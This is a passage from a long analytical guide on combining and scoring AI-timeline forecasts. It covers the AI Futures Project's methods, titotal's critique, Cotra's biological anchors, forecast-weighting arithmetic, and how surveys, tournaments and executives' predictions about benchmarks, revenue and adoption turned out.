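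### How much the agreement proves

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs for each one without calculating the resulting date. The AI Futures Project says its authors tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift figures.

This precaution makes it less likely that someone tuned the inputs to match. But the methods still have a lot in common:

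- *The model.* All three supply one number, the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the calculation is the same.
- *The compute assumptions.* If computing power grows more slowly than the authors expect, all three dates move later together. Halstead notes that these inputs dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more spending.
- *The forecaster.* One person chose each set of inputs, with one overall picture of how fast AI is moving.
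- *Other people's views.* Kokotajlo's doubling time already includes some of Lifland's opinion. Anyone who then averages their two forecasts counts that opinion twice. It also includes some of Greenblatt's, who in Redwood Research's post on software tasks described his own guesses about AI timelines as "pretty reflectively unstable".

Agreement among methods that share parts can be weak evidence that their dates are right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors in the shared parts move all three dates together with a standard deviation of three years, and that each method adds a separate error with a standard deviation of one year. A single method then has a total standard deviation of √(9 + 1) = 3.2 years. Averaging the three reduces only the separate errors, so the total falls to √(9 + 1/3) = 3.1 years. The three dates would typically lie within two years of one another even if all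 of them were wrong by a decade.

The agreement also depends on inputs that could easily have been different. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contrasts its 8-parameter model with the AI Futures model, which has 33 parameters. One of those 33 sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. So the time-horizon method gives a date within months of the other two partly because of the value Kokotajlo chose for this parameter.

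The agreement does show that his guesses are consistent with each other. If his uplift threshold had implied 2028 and his revenue threshold 2040, he would have had to explain the gap. He became *slightly* more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable.

The weights also hardly matter when the methods agree. If three methods all give late 2027, any mixture of them will too. Kokotajlo's choice of a 49.9% weight for the uplift method therefore affected his result much less than the growth rates and thresholds inside each method.

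### titotal's critique

The parameter that METR singled out was already controversial. In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. One of its main objections was to the *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one second or one week. A model like this gives an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. titotal saw little support for the curve in the historical data, and argued that many different curves fit the same few years of measurements but lead to very different dates.

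Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He accepted some of its points and promised several changes to the write-up, but he disagreed with titotal about method. One argument for the curve is that a system able to do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one. Another is that a system that outperforms people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches.

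This argument makes some acceleration plausible, but it gives no reason to choose 10% over 3%, so titotal's objection to the size of the effect still holds. It also gives no reason to expect the acceleration to begin now.

Lifland also never took the model's output as his own forecast. The earlier model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. His own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

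At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. But the new model still had the controversial parameter. When a reader commenting under titotal's critique set it to plain exponential growth, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved to 2042. By August 2026 the group listed disagreement about this parameter among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, and gave most weight to uplift, for which it thinks the shape of the curve matters much less.

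### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known earlier forecast with explicit weights. Researchers had long compared computers with the brain, usually using a single estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040.

Cotra instead used six estimates of the computing power needed to train transformative AI, and weighted them by judgement.

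| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | A network roughly comparable to the brain, with quick feedback on each task | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
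| Evolution | As much computation as the evolution of animal brains | 10% |
| Lifetime | Roughly as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| None of these | | 10% |

Her median for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now found it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough. In effect, she moved weight from some rows of the table to others. No milestone had resolved, so she based the change on her reading of the evidence rather than on a score. Her view has since moved further. After METR's study of Anthropic, she wrote in a comment quoted by Zvi that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

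The three neural-network rows hold 65% of the weight and depend on the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so if that estimate is wrong, all three are wrong in the same direction. This makes the mixture of six anchors less broad than it looks. The last row is the part of her method most worth copying, because it allows for the possibility that the right answer is not on the list.

### Equal weights and fitted weights

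When questions resolve often, forecasters can fit the weights to past results, but it is surprisingly hard to gain much by doing so. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that formulas with equal weights often predict about as well as formulas with fitted ones, provided that someone has chosen sensible variables and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Economists call a similar finding the *forecast combination puzzle*. A plain average of several forecasts often does as well as an average with fitted weights, or better, although in theory the best weights can't do worse than equal ones.

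The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Take two unbiased forecasts with independent errors, and let the squared errors average 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second (invented figures). With weight w on the first, the average squared error of the mixture is:

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 1.5

The best weight is 0.6, which gives an error of 0.60. Equal weights give an error of 0.625, only slightly worse. But a forecaster who fits the weight to a short record might choose 0.85, which gives an error of 0.76, so she risks more by fitting than she could gain over equal weights.

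Equal weights fail when one forecast is much worse than the other. If the first forecast has a mean squared error of 1 and the second has 9, the equally weighted average has 2.5, which is worse than the first forecast alone. Equal weights also fail when the list contains near-copies, because three versions of one model together get three times the weight of any other model.

Alur and colleagues provide some recent evidence. The table shows the Brier scores for several ways of combining ten runs of their language model.

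| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| A language model reads all ten and judges for itself | 0.1168 |
| Plain average, extremized by a fixed factor of √3 | 0.1076 |
| The same, with a factor fitted to similar questions | 0.1071 |
| The same, with a factor fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

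The simple averages are almost identical. Letting a language model weigh the ten forecasts made the result worse than a plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. The fixed factor did nearly as well as one fitted to similar questions, and better than one fitted to different kinds of question. The last comparison matters most for AI milestones, because any weights used for them would have to be fitted to other kinds of question.

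Fitting the weights can still improve the forecast. When Alur and colleagues combined their system with market prices on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the fit gave the system about a third of the weight. The mixture scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market and 0.126 for the system (lower is better). On another set of market questions, the fitted weight was very uncertain, with an interval from 0.42 to 1, and the mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075 alone.

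Another version of the system scored 0.1125, better than the unadjusted averages. It identified facts on which the ten runs disagreed, looked them up, and replaced the average only when its confidence in the result was high. A forecaster whose models disagree may likewise do better by finding out why than by adjusting the weights. For example, two timelines for the Automated Coder might differ mainly because one author believes Anthropic's staff surveys and the other believes METR's measurements.

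Recent success over a short period is an unreliable reason to depart from equal weights. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its predicted date for the superhuman coder with those of three *AI 2027* forecasters. All three moved toward FutureSearch's later date during 2025, but two of them moved back toward earlier dates early in 2026. Someone who gave FutureSearch more weight in January would have had reason to reverse that change by April.

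### How to get the answer you want

Suppose three models give 70%, 40% and 10% for the same milestone. Equal weights give 40%. An optimist can argue that the first model uses the newest data, assign weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and publish 55%. A sceptic can argue that the third has the longest record, reverse the weights, and publish 25%. Both arguments sound sensible, and the 30-point gap comes entirely from the choice of weights.

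Less obvious choices can have the same effect. Adding a second version of the 70% model moves the equal-weight answer to 48%. Switching to logarithmic pooling lowers the original 40% to 36%. The unit of averaging can also change the result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with their scenario. They got 58–66% of the predicted pace by averaging over categories, and 75% or 84% by averaging over individual predictions. They published both and explained their preference, which is the right way to handle such a choice.

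### Fixing the weights first

The best protection is to write down the weights, the pooling rule and the reasons before running the models. The forecaster should also write down what would make her change them. If she later finds a real error, she can correct it and publish both results.

She should give models that share most of their inputs a single combined weight. METR's 8-parameter model has a different structure, so it would add more to the AI Futures mixture than a fourth method inside the same framework. But it forecasts 99% automation of AI research, so she would first have to convert its dates into dates for the Automated Coder. Naam's data on real research tasks are also useful. His complaint that benchmarks are tidier than real work applies directly to time horizons, but less to uplift, which staff report from their actual jobs.

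She then sets aside some weight for "none of these models" and gives that case its own probability. Halstead's adjustment is similar. If he had put 20% on "none of these" and, in that case, given the Automated Coder a 20% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 40% chance by January 2035 (invented figures), his 70% and 90% would have become exactly 60% and 80%.

Events in November 2026 showed why the reserve is necessary. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this happening by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

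A forecaster with a reserve can use Bayes' rule to interpret such a surprise. Suppose she had put 90% of her weight on her models, which gave the event a 4% chance, and 10% on "none of these", under which she gave it 30% (the weights and the 30% are invented). Her overall probability for the event was then 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 6.6%, of which "none of these" contributed 3 points. After the event, the weight on "none of these" rises from 10% to 3/6.6, or about 45%, so she should now put much of her effort into finding a better model.

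Without a reserve, she can only keep the few simulated futures that match the new fact and discard the rest. Lifland and colleagues used this as one of several methods. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for the "superhuman AI researcher". This milestone is beyond the Automated Coder, and a company that reached it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also looked for why their model had failed, but reached no firm conclusion. The new dates are no more independent than those of August, because most of them rely on the same METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi uses the same evidence to put the chance that the milestone arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues all now think a 2027 arrival is likely.

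Finally, she publishes the range that other reasonable weights would produce. In the August table, for example, linear interpolation between the published dates gives the Automated Coder about a 69% chance of arriving by January 2029 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 35% in Lifland's. Halstead's figure is 50%. Equal weights give 51%. Giving Kokotajlo 60% and the others 20% each gives 58%, while giving Lifland the 60% gives 45%. She would publish 51%, with a range of 45% to 58%.

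This range covers only the disagreement about weights. In August, even Kokotajlo gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so no weighting of the three August forecasts could have made its arrival in 2027 more likely than not. By November, all three authors believed that it was.

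## How past AI forecasts turned out

No AGI forecast has yet resolved as "reached", and hardly any of the AI forecasts that have resolved were formal mosaics. Most of these forecasters gave a number with little or no explanation. A forecaster who wants to know how far to trust her own mosaic therefore has to learn from related questions, such as how well a model would score on a test or how much AI companies would earn by a given date.

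### Which errors show up first

In 2012 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from around 1950. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, and the experts' dates were much like everyone else's. All the dates that had already passed were wrong, but until human-level AI exists, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong.

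Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached biases the record in the opposite direction, toward forecasts that were too late. Suppose someone predicts in 2025 that two milestones will each arrive in 2040, and one arrives in 2026 and the other in 2060. Her forecast for the second milestone was too early, but at the end of 2026 only the first can be scored, and it was 14 years too late.

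Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem. For example, "What will the best score be on 31 December 2025?" has an answer on that day whether progress was fast or slow, so forecasts on such questions are the fairest evidence of bias.

In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting company's best forecasters to predict the top scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition maths problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Models reached 50% in June 2022, three years early. On MMLU, the test of expert knowledge described earlier, the forecasters expected 57% by June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. On a test of recognising deliberately distorted images, though, models improved more slowly than the forecasters expected.

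### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on the AI benchmarks. (QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.)

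| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

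The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So general caution about new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI. One possible explanation is that a laboratory can release a better model to everyone at once, whereas somebody has to build and pay for every hydrogen plant.

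Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Anyone who builds a mosaic forecast should therefore also record a plain extrapolation, to check later whether the mosaic was more accurate.

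### Benchmarks in 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Content | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
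|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good on the whole. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because many respondents wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of unwelcome scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do.

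The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% was accurate only because two groups of respondents erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points below the final result, and the median among people who answered afterwards about 10 points above it.

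Different testers also produced different scores. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. The gap had almost closed by December 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 40.3%, compared with the 40.7% that settled the survey question.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors, came third among the 421 participants. She reviewed her answers and found that they had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where she answered a week before the o3 announcement. Her forecasts and the survey's medians are evidence that people do not always underestimate AI.

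### Benchmarks in 2026

Todd (2026) reviews about 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd co-founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and belongs to the LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters described earlier.

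He is partly scoring himself. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype, so fast progress since then makes his article look better. He is open about his mistakes, but he counts three of his five LEAP forecasts as inside his stated ranges, even though two of those three concern the end of 2026, which had not come when he wrote. His figures are worth checking against their sources where possible.

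In 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025, which matches figures from OpenAI and Epoch AI, and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for 2026 was therefore more than 60 points too low, even though his forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, whose own forecast was 23%, says the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

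The two published results don't agree, perhaps partly because the test was small. A reader of the institute's article noted that the 33% was five correct answers out of 15 problems. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem but had solved three different ones between them. GPT-5.2's lead over the earlier models as a group was therefore smaller than a jump from one to five suggests. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low by either published figure, since the question will resolve at 33% or more, but this result can't support a precise estimate of their bias.

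Todd writes that most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that models had got there in April. But the Forecasting Research Institute's own report on the panel gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which passed the public's median but not the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

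The experts' forecast was probably too low because it implied too long a doubling time. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight and a half months to the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which is METR's original estimate from 2025. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.5 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

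The panel's longer forecasts imply an even slower pace. The median expert gave a 50% chance that models would reach eight hours by 2030, and the public's median was 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes less than 1.4 doublings, which is under ten months even at one doubling every seven months. The expert median makes sense only if progress soon slows sharply or METR runs out of tasks long enough to measure it.

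Todd gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points. On the S-shaped curve that most benchmarks follow, a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of a correct answer, and so does a rise from 10% to about 18%. Someone who sees a score rise two points near the bottom of the curve and expects two more will forecast far too low.

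When the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach 169 by the end of 2026. The record had already reached 174 by November, so her forecast was a little low. Her forecast the year before had been too high.

### A famous problem in mathematics

The surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, go back to 2016. Their median dates did not move steadily.

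| Year of survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | All occupations fully automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Over six years, the first date hardly changed and the second moved 26 years later. Then, in a year that included the release of ChatGPT, the first moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. As discussed earlier, the two wordings should mean nearly the same thing, so the second column may reflect how people answer the question more than it reflects AI.

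A group that uses its evidence well will sometimes move its dates earlier and sometimes later, and the latest shift should not let anyone predict which comes next. A forecaster who has good reason to expect the next survey to bring the dates forward again should move her own date now.

In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers also estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. By October, the company had claimed hundreds of further results.

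Taken at face value, this is the largest miss on record. Leading researchers had made the forecast less than two years earlier, and it was off by 28 years. Todd had given a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 a 7% chance, which he calls "woefully off". The LEAP panellists weren't much closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts gave a 60% chance to a weaker milestone, AI substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the idea as fantasy.

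Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd notes that this may take several years. His 7% forecast will have a squared error of 0.86 if the proof holds, and 0.005 if it fails and nothing else qualifies by the deadline. Until mathematicians settle this, a scorer should mark the question as pending, however likely she thinks the proof is to hold. The checking may continue past his deadline, which is why the software milestone defined earlier has separate dates for the system and for the evidence that it qualifies. For the researchers' survey, the other results might be enough without the proof, depending on which problems a judge accepts as comparable to a Millennium problem.

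### Revenue

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue more consistently than anything else. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Cotra, who had overestimated most of the benchmark results, forecast $17 billion.

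Part of this error came from the survey itself. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents reached $16 billion by multiplying the starting figure, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Actual growth was 4.75-fold. The total error can then be split into two factors:

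30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4)

1.9 = 1.36 × 1.40

On this reading, an outdated starting point caused almost half of the error, and underestimated growth caused the rest. Respondents wrote too few explanations to confirm that they all reasoned this way, but several mentioned multiplying by two or three. A forecaster who checked the starting figure could have removed much of the error without knowing more about AI.

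The pattern continued in 2026. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that the two companies were already at $100 billion in July. Cotra had forecast $110 billion for December with xAI included, and her range of $60 billion to $300 billion will probably contain the actual figure. Todd's median of $225 billion may be an overcorrection.

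The same forecasters were roughly right on most of the 2025 benchmarks but off by half on that year's revenue, which shows that ability and revenue do not always move together.

### Adoption and the wider economy

Forecasts about the use of AI at work have been closer. Todd reports that most panellists expected workers to use AI for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. For 2030, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours. Going from 5.7% to 18% in five years would require growth of 26% a year. If the figure of about 4.1% for November 2024 used the same measure, recent growth has been faster, at roughly 35% a year, so 18% may prove low, though it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

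Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or total employment by now, and they were right. Todd, who had predicted the same, acknowledges this. The employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs, described earlier, is compatible with that result because total employment kept growing.

This success is easy to overrate because national output and total employment rarely change course within two years, so the no-change rule would have done just as well. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s and someone who expects it never to do so would both have predicted little economic change in 2026. Seeing little change therefore barely helps to distinguish between those two views (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). It is evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment by now.

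Forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some of the higher forecasts assumed job losses that did not happen, so the same mistake led to errors in two answers.

### Executives' dates and a scenario's pace

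People who run AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions, and several of their dates have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a public list of prominent claims. By September 2026, five of the 11 on the list had settled, and only one had come true:

- *Elon Musk* predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger counts this as missed.
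- *Dario Amodei*, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025. Missed.
- *Sam Altman*, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Missed, though the phrase is so vague that another judge might disagree.
- *Geoffrey Hinton*, a pioneer of neural networks and not an executive, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Missed.
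- *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a writer on AI risk, bet that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This is the one that came true.

The success rate of one in five is weak evidence because it rests on only five cases, and the ledger deliberately selects the most prominent claims. It also uses AI models to check its verdicts. The verdict on Hinton's prediction depends on the criterion used. The ledger graded it on employment, by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's words were about capability, specifically whether AI would read scans better than radiologists.

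Todd judges the executives less harshly. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well. This rule is handy, but he chose it after seeing the results, and its range is so wide that the rule would be hard to prove wrong. It also doesn't help distinguish claims that come true late from those that never do.

The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* scenario twice. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. An event that the scenario places 24 months in would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and about 27 months at 90%.

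Progress may well have sped up between the two grades, but the method leaves room for doubt. The first grade depended on the choice of averaging method, as described earlier, and the forecasters are grading their own work. On at least one measure, actual progress is ahead of the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at about $65 billion.

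Todd adds that *AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median. Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario is therefore roughly what they expected, and a grade below 100% does not by itself show that they were overconfident.

### Why ten misses can be one surprise

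Todd's first explanation for his errors complicates his headline. In early 2025 a sensible person might have given a 50% chance that the fast trend would continue, and placed every benchmark forecast halfway between the fast and the slow path. All of these forecasts would be too low if the fast trend continued and too high if it didn't. Either way, ten benchmarks would give ten misses in the same direction, but the person would have made at most one mistake, and giving a 50% chance wasn't clearly a mistake.

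We can put a rough number on this using the 2022 tournament. Multiplying each group's four probabilities for the AI outcomes gives 0.0031% for the superforecasters and 0.20% for the experts. If the questions were independent, the results would favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of 65. But all four results reflect a single development, the rapid improvement of language models. With an invented correlation of 0.8, the earlier correction for correlated indicators reduces the factor to 3.4, which still favors the experts about as much as one good piece of evidence would.

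The number of respondents doesn't add independent evidence either. More than 400 people answered the AI Digest survey, but they were all forecasting the same benchmark results, so if a training method had failed that year, it would have surprised all of them.

Evidence from separate periods is worth more. Forecasters underestimated progress on language-model benchmarks in Steinhardt's first year, in the tournament, and on the LEAP panel. They were about right in the AI Digest survey. If forecasters were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate progress in each period, and the periods were independent, they would underestimate it in all of three given periods one time in eight. That is reason to suspect a bias, but hardly proof, particularly since the periods overlap and people write more about forecasts that went badly wrong.

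### Calibration, and whether skill lasts

Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges contain the answer about 80% of the time.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Public concern | 73% |
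| Revenue | 58% |

The five benchmarks average 81%, which is almost perfect. The revenue figure means that far too many people were overconfident. But each row depends on a single outcome, so the test has only seven results, despite its hundreds of ranges.

The survey also included yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company are too few to show much about calibration, but skill at forecasting benchmarks may not extend to forecasting a company's decisions.

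There is little evidence on how well forecasting platforms predict AI progress. Metaculus has a good record on short, clear questions in general. On its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the latest estimate of 42.4% was within two points of the result. But only 22 people took part, and an estimate made late in the year is easy to get right because most of the answer is already public. A fair test would compare a platform's forecasts made equally far from the deadline, such as a year ahead.

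Most resolved questions are also easy. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, draws many of its questions from short-term data series and markets. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions resolved so far mostly have short horizons and plentiful data, while the longer ones that depend on judgement are still pending. Good Judgment has an interest in making this objection because it sells superforecasters' services. The objection is still correct, and it applies equally to the superforecasters' own records.

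People who forecast well over short periods may not do so over long ones, because the tasks differ. Someone can forecast next quarter's test scores well by extending the recent trend. To forecast the software milestone, she also has to judge how far the trend must continue to reach it and whether the trend will change before then, and her short-term accuracy doesn't measure either judgment. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-term views to trust.

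This finding shows that accurate forecasters disagree with one another about long-range questions, so picking the best scorers would not have settled the argument. It doesn't show that they are bad at those questions, since nobody knows the answers. The groups in the tournament also differed very little in accuracy, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, which made any link hard to find.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a "no", which both groups think far more likely, would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Even a resolved question about AGI may therefore provide very little evidence about which group to believe.

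### A cautious correction for bias

A forecaster who keeps turning out too slow will want to raise her next forecast. Suppose she gave each of ten benchmark milestones a 30% chance, and six of them happened. She now gives the software milestone 30% as well. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The crude correction replaces 30% with 60%. In log odds, that is a move from −0.85 to 0.41, a shift of 1.25. But six out of ten could be partly luck, so she should apply only a share of the shift:

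share to apply = V / (V + S)

V is the variance she assumed for the bias before looking at her record. She expected the bias to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds, so V is 0.25. S is the variance due to luck. For n independent questions of which a fraction f came true, S is roughly 1/[n × f × (1 − f)], which here is 1/(10 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.42. The share is then V/(V + S) = 0.25/0.67, or 37%, and her forecast rises to 41%.

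That still treats the ten results as independent. If their correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent results. S then rises to 2.3, and the share falls to 10%.

| Method | Share of the shift | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 30% |
| Cautious, results correlated at 0.5 | 10% | 33% |
| Cautious, results independent | 37% | 41% |
| Crude | 100% | 60% |

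The answer depends on how large a bias she considered plausible to begin with. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the correlated results would justify a share of 30% and a forecast of 39%. She could reasonably publish anything from 33% to 39%, but her record does not support 60%.

The correction should also come from questions of the same type as the milestone. Her misses on benchmarks are relevant to the software milestone because it is also a test, though a harder one than any she has been scored on. They would be a poor reason to raise a forecast about unemployment, where people who expected little change have been right so far. She would need a separate track record for a revenue forecast, and she should first check that her starting figure is up to date.

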